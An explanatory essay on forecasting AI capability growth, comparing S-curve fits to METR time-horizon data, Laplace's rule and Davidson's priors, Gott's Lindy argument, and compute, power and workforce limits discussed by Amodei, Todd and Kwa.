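Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless fitted S-curves to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used the 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best-fitting plain logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. They took this to mean that AI capabilities might soon level off. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but had placed the inflection point far in the future.

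Ge and colleagues then proposed a reason for the slowdown. In their view, developers first improved the base models by using more data and making the models larger, until the cost became prohibitive. Training models to reason then provided a second source of growth, which will also run out. They expressed this as

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is the capability of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes, and R applies only to models trained to reason. B and R each follow an S-curve over release date. Multiplying them makes sense if reasoning amplifies whatever the base model can do.

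The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the two S-curves with exponentials and splines, and compared how closely each version matched METR's horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
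|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

They acknowledge the limits of this comparison. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their two-part models have more parameters than METR's exponential. They call the comparison unfair because they also fitted the curves in different ways. They had not established that base capability and reasoning multiply.

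They consider continued exponential growth plausible and describe their own account as an alternative worth considering. The conference version, *Position*, has a more assertive title but the same modest aim, and in it they call for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

The table is even less informative than these caveats suggest. The model with two exponentials turns into METR's single exponential when γ₂ is near zero, so its error would have been at least as small if Ge and colleagues had fitted both models by minimising the error in the table. Its error is more than eight times as large because they fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead. The larger error therefore isn't evidence against exponential growth.

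Measuring the errors in minutes is also a problem, because it gives the newest models nearly all the influence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's study, puts GPT-2's horizon at two seconds. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used then. When the errors are squared and summed, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% counts about 17 million times as much as missing GPT-2's by 10%.

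The position of the single S-curve, which has three parameters, thus depends almost entirely on the five models from 2025. METR's exponential would have the same error as reported if it missed one model by 71 minutes and matched the other fourteen exactly.

METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for every model. The electric-car study does the same, assuming that errors are proportional to the quantity measured. This assumption suits time horizons better than assuming errors of equal size in minutes for all models, since a half-hour error makes no sense for a two-second horizon. Scoring in minutes also puts an exponential fitted to logarithms at a disadvantage, because the S-curve was fitted to do well on that score. The best S-curve can always match or beat the best exponential on the data used to fit them, because an S-curve with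 a very high ceiling is practically an exponential.

Both inflection dates could be right, but they also follow the pattern in Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, where fitted inflection points tend to fall near the present whether or not growth is about to slow. The single S-curve bends less than six months before the end of nearly seven years of data, and the reasoning curve bends four months after Ge and colleagues published.

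### The next models

Ge and colleagues show the ceiling of the single S-curve only in a chart, but their other numbers give a rough upper limit. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025 and is higher by August, when it passes close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Half the ceiling must therefore be less than about that time, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the preprint's data. METR's original estimate for it, 4 hours 49 minutes, was already about that high, but the confidence interval was too wide for this to be decisive. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the preprint, and METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Mythos Preview, released two months later, reached roughly 16 hours.

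Part of the gap arises because METR changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also so uncertain that the true value could be below that ceiling. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote of the Opus result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Opus 4.6 alone therefore doesn't rule out the single S-curve. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with it because its result is more than twice the adjusted ceiling, though that measurement is rough too.

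The two-part model is harder to test because it was supposed to match METR's exponential until July. If GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks had doubled every seven months, record horizons would have been about six and a half hours in February and eight in April. The measured horizons were about twice as long, which is evidence against both the plateau and the slow exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising.

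### Alexander's list of premature forecasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters saw too early. Second place goes to the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency assumed that the amount of new solar power would level off, but it kept growing at about the same rate.

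Alexander's third example is the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon fall more slowly. In the countries he discusses, the rates kept falling steadily. He notes that South Korea's may finally have levelled off, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that it need not end just when someone analyses it. He wants anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it. Without such an explanation, he would base his forecast on how long the trend has already lasted.

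A list of failures can't show which mistake forecasters make more often, though. One could compile a similar list of exponentials that people extended too far, starting with OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, which was nearly 9,000 times too high when extended to 2025. The solar example is more persuasive because the solar diffusion study found the same error in its own fits and explained that a ceiling estimated from the early years of growth tends to end up close to the latest observation.

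### Stacked S-curves

Part of Ge and colleagues' criticism still holds even though the forecast failed. METR's exponential fits the logarithms of the horizons with an R² of 0.98, but an exponential could fit the early part of an S-curve equally well. Suppose a quantity grows exactly logistically and someone measures it once per initial doubling time, for twelve doubling times, up to the inflection point. A straight line through the logarithms would have an R² of 0.997, even though the quantity had reached half of its ceiling by the last measurement.

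*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four shapes: a straight line in ability, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted the data about equally well but led to very different forecasts.

The idea of two technologies that improve in turn has also held up better than the dates. Epoch AI found that treating reasoning models separately gave the best predictions across its three accelerating measures. More generally, many S-curves in succession can look like one exponential. Suppose that each new method eventually multiplies capability by a factor of 1 + g:

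capability ∝ (1 + g·S₁) · (1 + g·S₂) · (1 + g·S₃) · …

Each S is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 as developers learn to use that method. If g is 7, each method multiplies capability by eight, which is three doublings. With a new method every two years, capability doubles every eight months on average, and if the methods overlap enough, the combined line looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Growth can continue as long as new methods arrive, even though each one levels off. When they stop arriving, growth ends once the last method is exhausted, but until then the record is the same as if another method were coming.

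Ge and colleagues proved a related result for a fixed number of S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. All the components grow exponentially at first, and each stops contributing to growth soon after its inflection point. With ten components, the growth rate falls by a tenth when the first stops contributing, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. When only two are left, losing one halves the growth rate. Such a curve slows gradually before it levels off, which gives some warning, but there may be no warning when growth depends on new methods that arrive one at a time.

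By Alexander's account, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. As each approached its physical limits, a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. An engineer could have estimated the top speed of each kind of engine, but predicting the end of the trend would also have required knowing whether anyone would pay to develop the next kind.

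Ge and colleagues expect a plateau in AI only if there is no further breakthrough as important as reasoning, and say that only knowledge of the field can settle how likely one is. Their two-part model implies that growth slowed after July 2026. We can't yet tell from time horizons whether it did, because METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, as Nguyen and Fithian note.

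## Forecasting from how long AI has been attempted

When forecasters can't tell where a growth curve will level off, they sometimes reason from elapsed time alone. They may estimate how likely researchers are to reach a goal next year from how many years researchers have tried and failed. Or they may estimate how much longer a trend will last from how long it has lasted already. Both methods require a start date but little other data.

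### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every chance between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The probability of another sunrise is then

(N + 1) / (N + 2)

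It is as if we had seen two imaginary days before the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without.

The same rule can forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If each year is a trial and all n trials so far have failed, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2).

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, 70 yearly attempts will have failed, which gives a chance of 1/72 for 2027. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 leaves only 14 failures and gives a chance of 1/16. The later start date makes the estimate 4.5 times as high, with no new evidence about AI.

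In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule, counting from 1956, and found a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. He considered this too high because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is. After 70 years, the trial length hardly matters, though the start date still makes a large difference. Monthly trials since 1956 give a chance of 1 in 71 for 2027, almost the same as yearly trials.

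### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and hears only two things each year: how much effort has gone into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. To work out what this person should believe, he generalised Laplace's rule so that it has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes determines how slowly the forecaster abandons that first estimate as failures accumulate.
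- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count.
- The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers N = 300, which is like having seen one success in 300 imaginary years before the real ones began. The table compares the two at the end of 2026, with one virtual success in each.

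| Start date | Failed years | Laplace: AGI in 2027 | Laplace: AGI by end of 2036 | N = 300: AGI in 2027 | N = 300: AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1/72 | 12% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 1/28 | 27% | 1/326 | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 1/16 | 40% | 1/314 | 3.1% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 removes 56 failures but raises the chance for 2027 by only 18%, because 56 is small compared with the 300 imaginary years assumed here. The change would matter much more with Laplace's two imaginary years.

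With one virtual success, the start date and the first-trial probability are also interchangeable. Someone who began in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and has seen 70 failures now gives the next trial a 1/370 chance of success. Someone who begins today with a first-trial probability of 1/370 gives it the same chance, and both will respond to future failures in the same way.

The number of virtual successes matters less, within a reasonable range. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and researchers then fail for 50 years. The probability falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, only to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the extremes implausible and preferred values between a half and one.

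The forecast now depends mainly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimated by comparing AGI with other technologies and with mathematical conjectures. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and eventually built, in a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures such a list leaves out, he took 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The chance that someone solves a famous open conjecture in a given year is about 1/170, which suggests the same value for the first-trial probability. If only two technologies in history have changed society as much as AGI would, the probability should be below 1/130.

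Davidson called all these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With yearly trials from 1956, this range gave a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. Moving the start date to 2000 would have raised his best guess only from 4.2% to 4.8%. His remedy makes the forecast much less sensitive to the start date but much more dependent on a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, also stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of comparisons.

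### Trials counted in years, research or compute

People have tried to automate their work for thousands of years, so one could argue for starting the count in 5000 BC. But a year in the Bronze Age was a worse opportunity to build AGI than a year in the 1990s. Counting every year equally ignores this difference and gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, almost regardless of the first-trial probability.

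Davidson therefore gave early years less weight, scaling the weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. When he weighted years by world population, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 168 trials. Weighting by the growth of world output gave 220, and weighting by the growth of French output per person, a rough measure of technological progress, gave 139. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was around 3% under all three weightings, compared with 4.2% when the count starts in 1956.

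If years before 1956 deserve unequal weights, years since then may too, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI requires. It could be ten or a thousand times the amount done so far, so he treated each doubling of the total as an equally good opportunity to develop AGI.

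He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, would get the same forecast as before. AI research has grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by the number of papers, so it goes through about 2.5 times as many trials each year. That gives AI the equivalent of 160 ordinary years of trials by 2020 and another 40 by 2036, which raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

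If every researcher-year counts as one trial and the total doubles every seven years, Laplace's rule always gives about a 50% chance of success during the next doubling, because as many trials lie ahead as have already failed. It hardly matters whether the count starts in 1956 or 2000, since half of all the work ever done falls within the last seven years. A forecaster in 1970 would have given AGI the same chance of arriving within one more doubling as a forecaster in 2026. Davidson rejected this definition of a trial partly because forecasters using it would be just as optimistic after a thousand years of failure.

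His third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a model. He assumed compute would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive training run in 2036 would cost $100 million on a cautious view or $100 billion on an aggressive one. His central estimate with this definition was 15%.

The cautious view implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 came close to that in July 2025. Nearly all the trials implied for sixteen years therefore took place in about five. The additional failures lower the estimated chance that each new trial will succeed, but more trials now take place each year, which raises the chance of success in any given year.

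Davidson combined the three definitions, giving each a weight of 30% and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

The weights have to change as failures accumulate. Suppose that in 1956 someone gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule implies only a 1 in 65 chance that researchers would still be failing by 2020, so by then the weight on impossibility rises to 94%. The forecast for AGI by 2036 is then about 1%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule alone. A less optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100, instead of 1/2, would give a higher forecast of 6.3%, because the failures would be less surprising and would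 raise the weight on impossibility only to 29%.

### Whether failed years resemble losing lottery tickets

The method treats research as a series of similar trials, each with the same chance of success. On that assumption, a long run of failures suggests that the chance is low, as a long run of losing tickets would in a lottery. But research may be more like digging a tunnel through a mountain, where each day's work leaves less rock to remove. A crew that has dug for 70 years without breaking through may have a better chance of doing so tomorrow than it had in its first year.

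Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it makes little difference. He tried models in which AGI requires several achievements, keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. Requiring two achievements raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance after fifty years was within about a factor of two of the simple model's.

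The forecasts stay close together because these models contain no information about how much remains to be done. They assume only that at least one achievement is still missing and that it might be the last. Information about the remaining work can change the forecast far more. If three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of attempts at each, Laplace's rule gives only a 0.8% chance that researchers complete all three by 2036, compared with 20% for a single one.

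If we have information about how much compute AGI is likely to need at most, failure can raise the estimated chance of success at the next step instead of lowering it. In one variant, Davidson supposed that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, with a 20% chance that it needs more. At the outset, each tenfold increase in that range has a 4% chance of being the one that produces AGI. The chance for the next tenfold increase rises to 4.4% after a training run the size of GPT-3 fails to produce AGI, and to 5.2% after one the size of Grok 4 also fails. It rises because the remaining probability is spread over fewer steps.

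Davidson's defence therefore works for the person in isolation, who never sees what AI can do. He deliberately left out that evidence and described the result as a starting point that other evidence should revise. In 2021 he thought this revision should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, since the systems of the time were far from it. METR's time horizons and other measurements since then are the kind of evidence he excluded, so even his updated 4.6% is a poor summary of what a well-informed person should believe now.

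### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument that doesn't involve trials in the journal *Nature* in 1993. In 1969 he had visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. His travel plans had nothing to do with the wall's future, so he assumed he was seeing it at a random point in its lifetime. That gave a 75% chance that at least a quarter of its lifetime had passed, in which case it would stand for at most another 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

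In general, suppose that something has lasted a years and will last f more. If the present is a random point in its lifetime, the fraction a/(a + f) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that it ends within the next t years is then

t / (a + t)

Laplace's rule gives almost the same formula. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), and the extra 1 becomes negligible as trials become shorter.

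Setting t equal to a gives a chance of one half, so the median prediction is that the thing will last as long again as it already has, which is known as Lindy's law. The median is the right average to use because the formula gives extremely long lifetimes enough probability to make the mean infinite. Gott's 95% interval for the remaining time is very wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that means anything from about nine weeks to 273 years.

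Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* for anyone who doesn't trust detailed models of AI progress. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another within the hour is extremely unlikely. If it was ten minutes ago, the chance of another within the hour is 86% under Lindy's law.

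He then dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The table gives the results of the same formula for other start dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it ends within ten years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 83% | 2028 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 59% | 2033 |
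| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 42% | 2040 |
| 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 12.5% | 2096 |

Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. It also fits poorly with his own rule that forecasters should count from the last time the trend changed. Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024 would be such a change, and counting from it raises the chance from 22% to about 50%. By this rule, people who accept the 2024 acceleration as real should be less confident that the present pace will last than people who see one steady trend since 2019.

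Davidson distrusts the rule for a different reason. Laplace's rule and Lindy's law leave out what we already know about how long similar things last, so they tend to predict too short a life for anything new. For example, nobody expects a month-old building to fall down within another month, because most buildings last for decades. Davidson thinks the two rules work better for something that has already lasted much longer than anyone expected, since its age is then better evidence than the initial expectation. He also thinks half a virtual success is a reasonable choice. With that value, the median remaining time for an old trend is three times its age.

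### Random times and random observers

Gott's formula is correct on average for someone who looks at a random time, but it can be far off at any given time. According to Sevilla and colleagues, training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 until about 2010. A forecaster using Lindy's law in 1960 would have expected the trend to end in 1968, and one using it in 2000 would have expected it to end in 2048. The forecasts would have been too early until about 1981 and too late after that.

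Observing something at a random time also doesn't provide a probability unless one has some idea, before looking at its age, of how long such things last. Gott's formula follows from assuming that every scale is equally plausible, so that a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100. This is a natural assumption for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but someone who knows about buildings or data centres can do better.

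Few people ask about a trend at a random time. Wedding guests see a marriage when it is an hour old because couples invite them to the start, so its age is no reason to expect it to end soon. People may likewise ask how long AI progress will last because something has just surprised them. If surprises tend to come when the pace changes, people will often count from a very recent start and predict too early an end.

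People also couldn't ask how long a trend would last before anyone had measured it. METR's trend in time horizons starts with a model from 2019, but METR introduced the measure only in 2025. If the present is a random point in the period during which people could have asked, the relevant age is less than two years. The formula Alexander used then gives a slightly more than even chance that the trend ends within another two years, more than twice the 22% he got from the same data.

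A more radical reply replaces the random time with a random observer. The number of people interested in AI has grown quickly, so most of those who have ever wondered about its future are alive and wondering now. Suppose that their number doubles every d years until the trend ends. Half of them will then ask during the last d years. For an observer chosen at random from the whole group, the chance that the end comes within t years is

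1 − 2^(−t/d)

The formula no longer depends on the trend's age, provided the trend has lasted for several doublings. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, doubling every 3.6 years. If interest kept growing at that rate until the trend ended, a typical observer would have a 32% chance of seeing it end within two years. Gott's formula with a start in 1956 gives a 3% chance.

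Bartlett's bottle shows why the answers differ so much. The bacteria take an hour to fill it, so a random moment in that hour is on average 11:30, when the bottle is about a billionth full. But half of all the bacteria that live before noon live in the last minute, so a bacterium picked at random probably lives very near the end.

This reply also has serious weaknesses. It assumes that the number of observers grows exponentially until the end. If interest in AI levels off first, most observers may live during a long plateau, with plenty of time left. The result also depends on who counts as an observer. The numbers of AI researchers, people who have read about AI, and humans overall have grown at different rates, and the argument gives no basis for choosing among these groups.

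People using the argument at any earlier date when the number of observers was growing as fast would also have reached the same conclusion. They would have been wrong in most of those years, and half of all observers would have been right only because so many of them live near the end. Some philosophers also reject the step from "half of all observers" to "a 50% chance for me". A longer-lasting trend has more observers, so if we count histories with more observers as more likely to include us, this exactly cancels the reason to expect an early end.

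### When a goal is reached and when a trend changes

Davidson estimates when researchers will reach a goal, and Alexander estimates when a trend will change, but their formulas are nearly identical. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years, and Lindy's law gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within ten years. So the same 70 years of AI research can be evidence that AGI is far away or that progress will continue, and continued progress would bring AGI closer.

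A trend can also end in faster progress rather than a plateau. The change in 2024 was an acceleration, and METR's report on Anthropic describes another since October 2025. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so a 50% chance that the pace since 2024 ends within two years includes the possibility that AI starts to improve even faster.

Whether a trend will reach a goal depends on its rate as well as its expected lifetime. At the rate METR found for the period since 2019, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month in July 2028. At the rate since 2024, they would reach it in February 2027. If both trends are intact at the end of 2026, Lindy's law gives the older one an 82% chance of lasting long enough to reach that horizon and the younger one a 94% chance. The younger trend is more likely to end in any given month, but its chance is higher because it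 has to last only six more weeks.

The two kinds of forecast can conflict. If each year from 1956 counts as a trial, with a 1/300 chance of success on the first, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.6%. Lindy's law gives a trend that began in 2019 a 41% chance of lasting until then. With a doubling every 196 days, even a time horizon of 12 hours at the end of 2026 would grow to more than 2,000 working years by the end of 2036. Someone who accepts both the 2.6% and the 41% must therefore believe there is at least a 38% chance that AI will be able to do tasks of that length half the time and still fall short of AGI.

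Both could be true, since AGI as Davidson defines it covers virtually every cognitive task and METR's tasks are mostly software. But few people would find the combination plausible. Either time horizons are very weak evidence about AGI, or the 2.6% is too low for anyone who has seen the trend, or the trend is much less likely to last ten more years than its age suggests. We can't tell which from the number of years since 1956 or 2019.

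## End points that would make the present late

Whether 2026 is late depends on what lies ahead and how close it is. People who call the present late may expect AI to reach some level of ability soon, or its growth to run short of money, electricity and researchers. Others expect AI to speed up its own development until growth runs away. These end points have different dates, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

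### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

When Dario Amodei spoke of the end of the exponential, he meant AI that matches or surpasses Nobel Prize winners, can operate any software that people use for digital work, and can interact with the physical world. He did not mean that progress was about to level off. He told Patel that models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student, and were beginning to do the work of professionals and people with doctorates. He said that nobody has the AI he described yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if somebody did.

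Amodei had a "hunch", at about 50%, that this would happen within one to three years, so by early 2029 at the latest. He gave a 10% chance that it takes longer than ten years, and attributed half of that to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same interview he put the ten-year probability at 95% or 99%, so he was expressing strong confidence rather than reporting a calculation.

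Patel objected that the evidence from programming, Amodei's best case, was weaker than it sounded. AI may write 90% of the lines of code at some companies, but compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) have long written all the lines a computer runs. He saw no surge in new software, and he cited the METR study in which developers felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei agreed that lines of code are a weak measure. He estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and said that commercial pressure prevents Anthropic from fooling itself about productivity.

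Patel also objected that models can't learn on the job as people do. His video editors spend months picking up his taste and his audience's preferences, and he can't teach a model in the same way. Amodei replied that a model can already take in a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that developers may solve longer-term learning within a year or two. Patel then asked why this would be the last missing ability. A few years ago hardly anyone discussed it, and once AI has it, people may notice another. Amodei pointed to earlier supposed barriers that had disappeared with more compute, but nobody has a complete list of what human work requires. A threshold at human level may therefore be further away than it looks, even if AI passes every test that people have thought of so far.

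Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that revenue might lag the technology by one or two years, or conceivably five. A company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 and earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt. Even someone who believes the forecast has good reason to be cautious, so Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence of whether Amodei is right.

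### Money, power and people

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2025 that AI will either become powerful by around 2030 or slow down. Developers have improved AI by multiplying the compute and the number of researchers they use. The compute available for AI was growing about threefold a year, and neither it nor the workforce can keep growing so fast for long after 2030. Breakthroughs are most likely while these inputs are growing fastest. Progress will slow when the inputs do, unless AI has by then earned enough to pay for its next round of training or taken over enough of the research. Todd put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

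The argument resembles Davidson's method of counting each 1% increase in compute as a trial. Compute that triples every year doubles about 1.6 times a year. If growth fell to 25% a year, compute would double about once every three years. If every doubling is equally likely to produce advanced AI, the chance in any one year would fall to about a fifth of its earlier level.

Todd expected companies to be able to afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. Another tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which he compared to the Apollo programme, and the one after that would need trillions. Investment has grown faster than this suggests. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year. That total covers far more than one training run, but it shows that companies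 can invest hundreds of billions. At the same growth rate, the four companies would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present GDP of the United States.

Todd calculated that if AI chip sales stayed at their early 2025 level, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A tenfold increase would take it to 40%. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that tripling every year would bring this to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Amodei did the sum in his head, and not all the capacity would be in one country, but his estimate supports Todd's claim that power becomes a serious obstacle before the end of the decade.

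Amodei also estimated that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Three more years of tripling would raise the cost to about $80 trillion to $120 trillion in 2032, roughly the size of the world economy. He expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, but says that compute can't keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. He and Todd therefore largely agree about the inputs, but Amodei is more confident that AI will reach the threshold first.

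Limits on chip production lead to a similar date. Todd thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many as it did then, but that making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. If production doubles every year, as spending on chips was doing, it reaches five times that level in 2027 and fifty times in late 2030.

The limit whose timing is hardest to estimate is the number of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and at that rate it would employ 300,000 by 2033. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software. Staff numbers can't keep growing at that pace, but AI can take over part of the work, so a shortage of people matters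 less as AI improves.

A large error in any of these limits would not move Todd's date far. At threefold growth a year, a limit ten times higher delays the end by only about two years, just as the extra bottles in Bartlett's story gave the bacteria only two more minutes. The premise that fast growth in inputs must end by the early 2030s is therefore fairly secure.

It is less certain how much AI progress would slow afterwards. Todd calculated that if growth fell to 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. His figure is right if compute and algorithmic efficiency together grow by 50% a year. If each grows by 50%, their product multiplies by 2.25 each year, and the leap takes about seven or eight years.

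### Slower inputs and continued automation

Todd allowed for hybrid outcomes, such as a gradual slowdown that delays advanced AI until the early 2030s. Thomas Kwa worked out an example in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumed that the human research workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth falls from twofold a year to 1.25-fold over the following decades. The efficiency of AI software, S, improves at the rate

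dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

L is the human workforce, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and the higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI automates half of the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The share f rises along an S-curve as effective compute, C × S, increases.

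Kwa's median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, three years after growth in inputs begins to slow. He made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never does all of the research and that the time horizon doesn't grow faster than exponentially. In his simulations, a median date after 2036 requires both rapidly diminishing returns and slow automation. He says progress could also stall if growth in inputs slows around 2030 and companies find no new uses for compute.

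Much of this result depends on how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa assumed that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much. At the growth rate he assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. He calls his parameters educated guesses, spent about 15 hours on the project, and says nobody can usefully test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model shows that near-complete automation is possible despite a slowdown in inputs, but the year 2032 deserves little weight.

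### Growth with a finite end date

Because a hyperbola has an end date, it makes sense to ask how far away that date is. If the time horizon followed the simplest hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and its next doubling took 131 days, it would become infinite in 262 days. The acceleration can also be gentler. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, and the next takes d, endless doublings take

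d / (1 − q)

The table starts with a doubling of 131 days. From a horizon of 12 hours, ten doublings lead to about six working years.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 100% (exponential) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | never |
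| 110% | 5.7 years | 21 years | never |

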